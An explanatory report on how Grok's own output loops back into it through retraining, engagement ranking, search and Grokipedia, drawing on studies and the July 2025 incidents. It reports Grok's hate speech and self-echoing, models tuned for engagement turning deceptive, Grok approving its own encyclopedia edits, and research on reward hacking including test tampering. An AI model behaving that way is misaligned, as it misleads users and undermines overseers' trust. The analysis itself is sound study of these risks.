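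After t rounds, the rule has multiplied each text's original probability by e^(t·r), before rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution is also the solution to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of post-training. In that method, a setting called β determines how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and t rounds of curated retraining correspond to β = 1/t. A company that kept training its chatbot on the chatbot's most popular posts could therefore tune it to an audience's tastes, even unintentionally, without building a reward model.

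Without fresh human data, the average of e^r, where r is an item's reward, rises in every round until the model produces only the highest-reward items it could produce at the start. Each gain depends on how much the rewards vary, so the gains shrink as the outputs become more alike. Some variety can remain if many different items tie for the highest reward.

If each round also includes real data, the average reward still ends up higher than at the start, but the model stays within a limited distance of the real data. The proof of this limit requires the synthetic share to be below 1/K, where K is the number of items users choose from (a quarter for four items). Picking one item out of K can make a text at most K times as common, and below that share, mixing in real data outweighs this boost. A loop may also be stable with a larger synthetic share.

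Ferbach and colleagues ran experiments on toy data and small photographs, but not on text. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures in ten categories and trained on 2,500 that a simulated user picked. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the pictures within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was how confident a classifier was about a picture, whatever the category. The mix of categories still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the data were real photographs, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the reward rose before leveling off.

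The second run is the more useful warning for a platform because selection can favor extreme or one-sided posts even if nobody prefers them, as long as those posts tend to have more of whatever the selection rewards.

### How fast extreme posts could spread

Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's posts are extreme, and selection keeps them three times as often as its other posts. If s is their share in one round, their share in the next is

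3s / (1 + 2s)

In a closed loop with no human text, the share rises from 2 percent to 5.8 percent after one round, 15.5 percent after two, about 36 percent after three and 83 percent after five.

Fresh human text changes the outcome completely. If people write 80 percent of each round's data, and 2 percent of their posts are extreme, the next share is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 3s / (1 + 2s)

The share of extreme posts in the data settles near 3.6 percent. As long as extreme posts are rare, selection triples their share of the chatbot's text, but that text is only a fifth of the data, so each round carries over about 0.6 times the previous share. If the chatbot wrote more than a third of the data, this factor would start above 1 and extreme posts would multiply at first. Their growth would slow as they became more common. If the chatbot wrote half the data, their share would level off at 28 percent.

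This calculation applies selection only to the chatbot's text. Engagement ranking treats human posts the same way, so the table also shows the result if selection keeps extreme posts three times as often no matter who wrote them. The first column gives the mix before any selection of human posts. The 64 percent row matches GrokSet, the collection of Grok conversations, and the last row matches Grok's estimated share of X's new tokens.

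| Text not written by the chatbot | Extreme share if selection applies to chatbot text only | Extreme share if selection applies to all text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises toward 100% | Rises toward 100% |
| 50% | 28% | 54% |
| 64% | 11% | 27% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 99.6% | 2.0% | 5.8% |

In the last row, the loop contributes almost nothing, because selecting human posts this way would have raised the extreme share from 2 to 5.8 percent even if Grok had never posted. So for pretraining on X, how engineers choose among human posts probably matters much more than whether the data includes Grok's replies. Post-training is different, because a data set built from recent conversations with Grok could come close to the GrokSet row.

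The factor of three is hypothetical and could just as well be below 1. If human raters or a safety filter kept extreme posts a third as often as others, three closed rounds would cut their share from 2 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Companies train chatbots to avoid such content, so a feedback loop through post-training could counteract one through likes.

### Whose preferences do the selecting

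The theory of Ferbach and colleagues assumes one fixed reward, but X's users want different things and sometimes act together. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that curation by people with differing preferences can preserve variety. Its experiments include retraining GPT-2 on texts chosen by users who disagree about length. A divided audience may therefore preserve variety better than a single reward model trained on everyone's average likes.

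Organized groups are a greater danger. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated hostile users who chose items to steer an image model away from what ordinary users preferred. Adding real data moved the output back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack. On X, a few thousand coordinated accounts might be able to do something similar by liking one kind of Grok reply, if xAI used likes without checking who gave them.

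*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to users whose preferences change as they see more of the model's output, and identifies this drift as a further risk. The choice of real data to mix in can then steer where the model and users' preferences end up.

Adding a second model can reverse the effect of curation. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's output. If both use enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. The researchers then examined whether adding curated data for one model brings that model closer to what its own users want.

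In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave one image model simulated users who liked warm colors and another simulated users who liked cool ones. Half of each model's data was real and half was curated. They then added 2,000 curated images per round for the warm model, which raised its curated share to 60 percent. The extra data helped when no more than 30 percent of the warm model's synthetic images came from the cool model. Above that share, it made the warm model worse at pleasing its own users.

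One cause is that a curated set containing the other model's images also reflects the other audience's taste. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the curated data push in the right direction, but the two models' influence on each other reverses the final effect. In a test with two small language models, one that summarized long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, training on each other's material hardly changed how well either did its own task. Models that do different jobs may therefore influence each other less than models that compete for the same readers.

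X also contains text from ChatGPT and other chatbots, whose users may want quite different things from an answer than Grok's users do. If xAI selected popular AI text without separating Grok's from the rest, more selection would not necessarily make Grok better for its own users. But Zhang and colleagues prove that, as long as real data stay above the level needed for stability, the change in alignment is at most proportional to the synthetic share, so it should be small on a platform where most text is written by humans.

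### What engagement ranking favors on X

The best experiment on Twitter's ranking predates Grok. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). One set was the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

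The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed normally differ from one another.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
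| Whether readers wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People's engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted to see, especially in politics. An engineer who treated likes and replies as a measure of quality would tend to select angrier text that readers valued less.

Ranking by stated preferences instead has its own bias. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. Anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. If xAI rewarded Grok only for replies that users rated highly, Grok might become calmer but also more inclined to take the user's side.

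The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and it recorded each user's feeds at a single point in time. Milli and colleagues note that people may learn to write what the ranking rewards, which would also change the chronological feed and make the comparison understate the long-term effect.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a survey of 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them, because people engage more with what they disagree with.

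Both studies measured what people see, not what a model trains on. If xAI sampled posts from its database at random, a post with a million views would be no more likely to be chosen than a post with none. Ranking would then affect training only indirectly, through the replies and quotes that prominent posts attract and through what users learn to write.

### Training on popular posts

Popular posts can make poor training data, at least for small models. For *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) built two data sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a public collection of a million Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. The "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no engagement.

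The researchers continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on these posts or on mixtures of the two sets. They then gave each model the same short instruction training. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model answered with written reasoning, and on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts.

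| Share of junk posts | ARC-Challenge score | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Training on the control posts lowered the model's score on the science questions by about 5 points, while training on the popular posts lowered it by about 20. Models trained on junk often skipped some or all of the reasoning steps in their wrong answers. More instruction training and further pretraining on clean text repaired only part of the damage.

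The model also became less safe. On AdvBench, a test of whether models follow harmful instructions, its risk score was 61 before training on posts, 68 after the control posts and 89 after the junk posts. Xing and colleagues also report a rise in "dark" personality traits, but these results are less convincing because the scores did not always rise with the share of junk. The model's psychopathy score was 40 with no junk, 29 with half junk and 76 with only junk.

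The two sets differ in length as well as popularity, which makes it hard to say what caused the harm. Xing and colleagues examined the two factors separately and found that popularity was the better indicator of the overall effect. They also used a language model to sort posts by content into a second pair of data sets. Training on posts classified as superficial or attention-seeking did less damage than training on the popular ones. It led to an ARC-Challenge score of 67.7, compared with 76.6 for posts classified as high quality.

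This experiment did not test a platform loop, because people wrote nearly all the posts, the models being tested wrote none, and there was only one round of training. The models were also small, and the last stage of their pretraining used only tweets, whereas xAI mixes posts from X with many other sources. The 20 percent row is closer to normal practice, and it did only slightly worse than the control. Still, the experiment shows that choosing training text by engagement can be harmful even when people wrote the text.

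### Tuning a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to compete for audiences simulated by other language models in three settings: selling products, running for election and posting on social media. The models learned from the messages the audiences preferred, much as a chatbot would if its developer used likes as rewards.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
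|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These problems appeared even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The changes are relative, so nearly three times as much disinformation could still be a small share of posts if it was rare to begin with. Real users may also punish false claims either more or less harshly than simulated users do.

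This experiment is closer to post-training than the study by Xing and colleagues is. It also shows a faster route to the same outcome as curated retraining, since a reward can amplify a preference in one generation of models instead of several.

### Grok's part in X's ranking system

xAI's technology now helps to rank the platform on which Grok posts. X first released code for its Grok-based ranking system on 20 January 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The system fills the For You feed, which users see by default when they open the app. SpaceXAI's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, hosts both this code and the prompts for the Grok account.

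In the notes to its May update, X (2026) describes how the feed works. For each request, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with. A model called Phoenix then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or report each one, among other actions. The final score is

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

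with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting.

Phoenix uses the same type of neural network as Grok-1, an early version of Grok whose parameters xAI published, but adapted for recommendations. It predicts users' behavior from their past engagement and does not write replies. X has removed nearly all hand-written ranking rules, so the model has to learn what people respond to from their behavior. The notes contain no evidence that Phoenix gives Grok's posts special treatment.

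X also runs a separate service, Grox, that analyzes what posts say. X says its uses include detecting spam, sorting posts by topic and enforcing X's policies. According to Aras in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the code shows that Grox also gives posts a quality score and a "slop" score, and rates replies from 0 to 3 in the context of their conversation. X left out the prompts behind these scores, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as slop or as a good reply. Machine Learning At Scale, a technical newsletter, found that Grox saves its reply scores in X's data store.

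Grox could affect the loop more directly than Phoenix. X's posts already have scores attached, and engineers could use them to filter training data for quality. xAI's software would then determine which of Grok's replies are used to train Grok. There is no evidence that xAI uses the scores this way. If it did, the result would depend on which kinds of posts score well. Xing and colleagues cite research showing that language models give longer answers higher scores when evaluating text, which would tend to favor a chatbot's full sentences over a person's five-word reply. A good slop detector might instead remove much of the platform's AI text.

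In August 2026, X published a much larger version of the code, including the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. An AI-assisted reading of that release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect.

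Several other rules in the August code limit how far Grok's replies spread in the For You feed. The system multiplies the score of every reply by 0.75, even when the viewer follows the account that wrote it. It usually shows only one branch of a conversation. It also lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, to 62.5 percent for the second and eventually to 25 percent, so an account that posts hundreds of thousands of replies a day cannot fill anyone's feed. None of these rules is specific to Grok, and they do not necessarily affect the order of replies inside a thread, where most people would see Grok's replies.

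Publishing the code has not made the system easy to audit. The researcher Gregor Wiedemann said in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the Grok-based code is less transparent than it might seem. Earlier versions showed a preference for Musk's posts. A preference that a neural network learned from data would not appear in the code, and outsiders cannot check whether X runs the code it publishes.

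### The effect of Grok's weaker engagement

Grok's replies attract less engagement than people's, so ranking by engagement should on average rank them lower. The gap in replies received matters most, because a predicted reply has ten times the weight of a predicted like.

Suppose Phoenix gives a typical human post a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply. With the August weights, these add 0.010 and 0.025 to the post's score, for a total of 0.035. If a Grok post's chances were lower by the gaps found in GrokSet, 8.3 percent for likes and 37.5 percent for replies, it would score about 0.025, or 29 percent less. The two starting probabilities are hypothetical, and the real formula includes many more actions, some of which may favor Grok.

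Selecting training data by engagement would limit how many of Grok's replies are included in the same way, which counts against the idea that X's ranking will flood Grok's training data with Grok's own words.

Selection can still occur among Grok's replies despite their lower average. Most get no likes, so a rule that kept only replies with at least one like would discard most of Grok's text, and the remaining replies could differ greatly from typical ones. The next model would then train on fewer Grok replies, all of which at least one user had liked.

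That audience may be very small, since few people see a typical reply. The user who tagged Grok is often the person most likely to press the like button, and users who want support in an argument probably like a reply more often when it agrees with them. If xAI rewarded likes without correcting for this, it could train Grok to side with whoever asks, even if the ranking system never showed those replies to anyone else.

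## When the chatbot looks up earlier posts and pages

Likes can change Grok's replies only after xAI trains a new model on them, but a search can change a reply within minutes. When Grok answers in a thread on X, its input includes the system prompt (xAI's standing instructions), the posts above the question, and any search results. Those posts and results can include Grok's own earlier replies.

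A typical search on X probably returns few of Grok's own posts. If Grok wrote a share g of the posts that match a search, and the search returned k of them at random, the chance of getting at least one of Grok's would be

1 − (1 − g)^k

In one published test of Grok 4, described below, the searches returned 19 posts from X. With k = 19 and g = 0.2 percent, the Grok account's estimated share of all posts, the chance that at least one of the returned posts is Grok's own is about 4 percent. But Grok's share of the posts on a disputed claim can be much higher. At a share of 5 percent, the chance is 62 percent, and at the share in GrokSet, more than a third, at least one Grok post is nearly certain to appear. Real searches do not pick posts at random, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

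### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in a 1992 video game. xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the days before. Over the weekend of 4 July, it added lines to the published system prompt, including an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

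The second change was unintended, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update added instructions that xAI had retired. They stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's replies on the afternoon of 8 July.

xAI's staff then removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

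The line about tone explains why the replies echoed the posts around them. A model is more likely to write an abusive reply when its input includes an abusive thread. Post-training and instructions normally counteract this, but the retired instructions required Grok to match the thread's tone. In one case, a troll account called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok's replies on the subject used an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

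Each reply then became part of the thread. If another user tagged Grok further down, its input could contain its own hostile replies as well as the users' hostile posts. xAI said the instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had triggered in a thread, including hate speech. xAI did not say how often Grok was echoing its own earlier replies. This version of the loop doesn't require a search, and it can repeat as fast as people post.

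Separately, xAI said the instruction to be engaging led Grok in some cases to ignore its core values and voice unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user. This resembles the effect of engagement selection, but it came from a line of text and appeared overnight.

Microsoft had a similar failure with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Users got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by using a function that made it repeat whatever they typed. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Both companies had built chatbots that imitated users in some way, and hostile users gave them offensive text to imitate.

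### How the meme came back through search

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Some users asked it for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet, and the results included a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement of 15 July quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models.

This is a documented case of the whole platform loop. Within a week, Grok posted a name, people turned it into a joke, and a newer version, Grok 4, found the joke through search and used it in answers about itself. Retraining is very unlikely to have caused this, because Grok 4 came out only a day after the posts. xAI did not say whether the search found the meme on X or on other websites, or how many users received such an answer.

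### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's views

Grok 4 also searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject. It found ten web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel".

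Another user asked the same question, and Grok 4 searched X for posts by the Grok account instead. It found no recent ones on the topic, so it searched the web for Grok's reported stance and answered "Palestine". The two runs gave opposite answers because each took what was supposed to be the model's own opinion from a different source.

Grok's behavior also depended on the wording and topic of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. The Decoder reported that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion, free speech and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

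Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called the behavior deliberate deception. Willison thought it was probably unintended. The system prompt did not mention Musk's views, and it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that the model had linked its own identity to xAI and xAI to Musk, so a request for its opinion led it to search for Musk's. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. That is the company's own account, but it explains the effect of changing "you" to "one" better than a simple instruction to follow Musk would.

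### What xAI altered

xAI deleted the retired instructions and said that it had restructured the system that used them. For Grok 4, it added a line saying that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another new passage covered questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. It said that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on these subjects and told the model to avoid searching for them.

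These changes treat Grok's old output as a bad source of opinions and facts about Grok, but they do not cover its old claims about anything else. Grok could still find and repeat the wrong date it gave for the bridge in the earlier example.

A prompt can also exclude sources for worse reasons. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to disregard sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. xAI began publishing its prompts that May, after another unauthorized change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. But other code added the instructions that caused the July incident, so outsiders who read only the published prompt would have missed them.

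### Prompt, retrieval and training

The timing is the best evidence that the prompt triggered the antisemitic replies. xAI said the faulty update did not change the underlying language model or affect the company's other services. A New York Times test also shows how much a prompt can change Grok's answers. According to The Decoder, the paper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it used the 16 May prompt, but answered directly with a July prompt.

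Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Messing argued that a company would normally prevent hateful replies through post-training, so one line in a prompt should not be enough to cause them. Messing was commenting on the published line about politically incorrect claims, before xAI disclosed the retired instructions. Grok 4's prompt still contained that line on 11 July, which suggests that the line alone was not enough to cause such replies, although Grok 4 was a newer model.

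The two explanations are compatible, because the prompt may have triggered the replies while training determined how easily a few sentences could bring them out. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that the model contributed as well as its instructions. Days later, according to Techdirt, he complained that it was hard to adjust Grok without pushing it from one political extreme to the other.

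| Episode | Part played by the prompt | Part played by retrieval | Part played by training | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic replies, 8 July | Retired instructions told Grok to match the thread | Posts in the thread supplied the tone and material; xAI did not mention searches | Probably made the model easy to tip | How much hateful text Grok had trained on, and how often it echoed itself |
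| "MechaHitler" as a surname | No known instruction caused it; a new one was the remedy | A search returned the meme | Too soon for training on the July posts | Where the search found the meme |
| Searches for Musk's views | The prompt did not mention Musk | Searches supplied his posts and articles about him | Probably produced the habit of searching for them | Which data or rewards produced the habit |

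### How answers narrow when a model reads its own articles

The July incidents show that a chatbot's words can come back to it through search, but they don't show what happens when this occurs repeatedly. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated that repetition with commercial models in *RAG Collapse*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. Both researchers work for Graphite, a company that studies how brands appear in search results and chatbot answers.

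The researchers used 1,019 questions with no single correct answer. Most asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and the rest asked for advice. For each question, the researchers collected web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model answered the question ten times from these pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into an online article, which was added to the sources for the next round.

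The researchers tried this in three ways, without changing the model's parameters. In "Replace All", the new articles replaced every source after the first round. In "Replace One", one article replaced one original source in each round. In "Search", the articles joined the originals in a growing pool, from which a search tool selected the ten most relevant passages.

For comparison questions, Druck and Smith counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items. For advice questions, they counted the answers as collapsed when another model judged that every pair it checked said essentially the same thing. The table shows the share of questions with collapsed answers in the first round and at the end.

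| Simulation and model | Comparison questions, start → end | Advice questions, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2, larger set of questions | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

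Overall, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (about 80 percent) ended in collapse. When the researchers added no model-written articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

In Replace One, 23 percent of comparison questions had already collapsed after the model's own text replaced a single source, and 29 percent had collapsed once it replaced all of them. In one example, about the best streamers on the live video site Twitch, the first ten answers did not all name the same streamers. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One who had started in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who had often appeared was no longer named. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained.

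The model's own articles had so much influence because it cited them far more often than other sources. In the second round of Replace One, it cited 7.4 percent of the original pages that a detector classified as human, 9.4 percent of those classified as AI-written, and 38.9 percent of its own articles. Its articles also scored higher for organization, relevance and how directly they answered the question. Among sources with top marks on all three, it still cited its own articles 2.9 times as often as the others. In a regression that controlled for eight measures of quality, the advantage was 26 percentage points.

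Druck and Smith could not tell whether the cause was the articles' style or their content, which matched what the model would have answered anyway. Cutting the text into smaller passages slowed the narrowing, which suggests a complete answer in one place has more influence. Grok's replies on X are also complete answers, so they may have some of the same advantage if a search returns them.

The answers also exaggerated whatever was common in the sources. An item usually appeared in more of the ten answers than of the ten sources. The number of answers naming an item reached its maximum once about five sources mentioned it, so an item in half of the sources could look like a unanimous choice. Rare items were the most likely to disappear, but even items named in all ten of the first answers were missing by the end in 7 to 10 percent of cases. Losses tended to be smaller for questions with longer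 and more varied first answers, although the link was modest.

X differs from these simulations in ways that should slow the narrowing. People keep adding posts to X, whereas Druck and Smith added no new human text. After 30 rounds, about three-quarters of a pool that started with ten pages would be model-written articles, while the Grok account writes about 0.2 percent of posts on X. The simulations also did not include Grok or short posts. They left out questions with one correct answer, so they do not show whether a wrong date would spread the same way.

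Druck and Smith also did not find the effect in a chatbot that people use. They found that 43 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 looked AI-written, up from 39 percent in January, but they could not tell which of these pages ChatGPT had written. In their tests, AI text that the chatbot had not written itself had no special influence, so the overall share of AI pages is a poor measure of the risk.

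### Grokipedia

Grok's text can also return to Grok through Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, as reference pages instead of posts. Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of them and compared them with Wikipedia. About 56 percent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were mostly very close to the originals. The others differed more, especially on controversial topics. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organization behind Wikipedia, but did this study independently.

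Some Grokipedia articles used Grok as a source. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations of conversations with Grok that users had shared publicly, and 232 citations of the Grok account on X. In one such conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. Grok gave a long answer and called part of it speculative. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt then cited the conversation for a statement about a food contamination scandal and public trust.

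A single family of models can write both a claim and the article that relies on it, which has been called "LLM auto-citogenesis". Citogenesis is a joke term for the way a false claim gains a source when somebody copies it from an encyclopedia and the encyclopedia then cites the copy. A reader may take the numbered citation for outside support.

Only about three in every 100,000 citations on Grokipedia were to Grok. But that was nearly three times as many as the 445 to Wikipedia and its sister sites, even though they supplied much of the text.

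Grok later took over much of the editing too. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggested changes to Grokipedia and deciding which suggestions to accept. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. Many of its suggestions seemed to draw on daily news or trending topics on X. In one case, Grok suggested adding that Musk had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a day after the release of files that mentioned Musk several times.

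The loop can therefore also take a longer route through the articles. Posts on X can prompt Grok to edit one, and the edited article can then turn up in a search when somebody asks Grok about the subject. Editing stopped in spring 2026 and resumed that September, so for several months old claims in the articles could still spread, but no new ones could be added.

Other chatbots cite Grokipedia. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) counted 356,200 citations of it in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI products, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. The data come from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools and employs Law. Ahrefs estimates that Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but 1,615 times as much search traffic, so relative to search traffic, chatbots cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

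The analytics company Profound estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to the trade publication Storyboard18. Even so, a claim that began with Grok could return to X in an answer from ChatGPT.

There is less evidence about Grok itself, because Law's count did not include it. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Grok (June 2026)* (Law, 2026), a separate ranking of the sites Grok cited in answers to US queries, put Reddit first. Grok therefore draws heavily on at least one other site where people can post AI text. PPC Land reported that Grokipedia's instructions to web crawlers restrict other AI companies but not xAI. The instructions leave xAI free to train on the site but do not show that it has.

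### Training on text about how AI behaves

A search result affects an answer only while the search keeps returning it, but text in a training set can affect a model whenever the subject comes up. The many posts, jokes and news stories about "MechaHitler" appeared well before the June 2026 cut-off for xAI's latest training data, although xAI may have filtered them out. A later Grok could learn from them that Grok behaves this way, even if the data included none of Grok's own posts from July 2025.

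Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents, one describing the company's chatbot Claude as a system that does this and the other as one that does not. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, but training on them still changed how often models did it. Further training similar to that of a commercial chatbot removed the most serious behavior, such as tampering with the tests for a program, but some milder effects could remain.

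In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. They measured how often each model chose the harmful option in test scenarios. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised this rate, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45 percent to 9 percent. Post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

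In both experiments, the researchers wrote synthetic documents and added them in concentrated amounts. Posts about Grok's failures would be a much smaller part of its training data, and many of them condemn or mock the behavior. Choosing an option in a test scenario is also different from replying to a hostile thread. Neither experiment tested whether ordinary social media posts about one named chatbot change its successor.

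If later versions of Grok are trained on posts about the incident, xAI's prompt fix could become less effective. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to ignore statements about itself on the web and X and rely on "the identity you already know". Grok 4 acquired that knowledge before the incident. A model trained on later posts could have the meme in its parameters, and an instruction not to search wouldn't remove it. xAI could counter this by training Grok on examples of how to describe itself, which would probably influence it more than scattered jokes in a pretraining corpus.

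## How readers carry the chatbot's words and views back

Grok's phrases and opinions can still feed back into it through human readers even if xAI removes the Grok account's posts from both training and search. A perfect detector of AI text would not prevent this, because people who have picked up those phrases or opinions write their posts themselves. As Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism*, this social loop runs whether or not anyone retrains a model, and it shapes the text that later models train on.

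Nobody seems to have traced a phrase or an opinion from Grok through human posts into a later version of Grok. The evidence covers separate steps of that path, and it is strongest for the step where a machine's answers influence people's own judgment.

### How people pick up a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a small feedback loop in the laboratory and measured the bias at each stage. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

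New participants then judged each set of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their initial judgments also shifted, because they had learned the classifier's bias and were applying it to new faces. Those judgments were "more sad" 50 percent of the time at the start, 56 percent on average while participants worked with the classifier, and 61 percent in the last block of trials.

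The classifier exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3 percent switched to "more sad", it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 percent of them "more sad", it labelled every set "more sad". If the faces don't help predict the label, the classifier will be right most often by always choosing the more common one. A chatbot that always gives its most likely verdict on a disputed claim could exaggerate a narrow majority in its training data in the same way.

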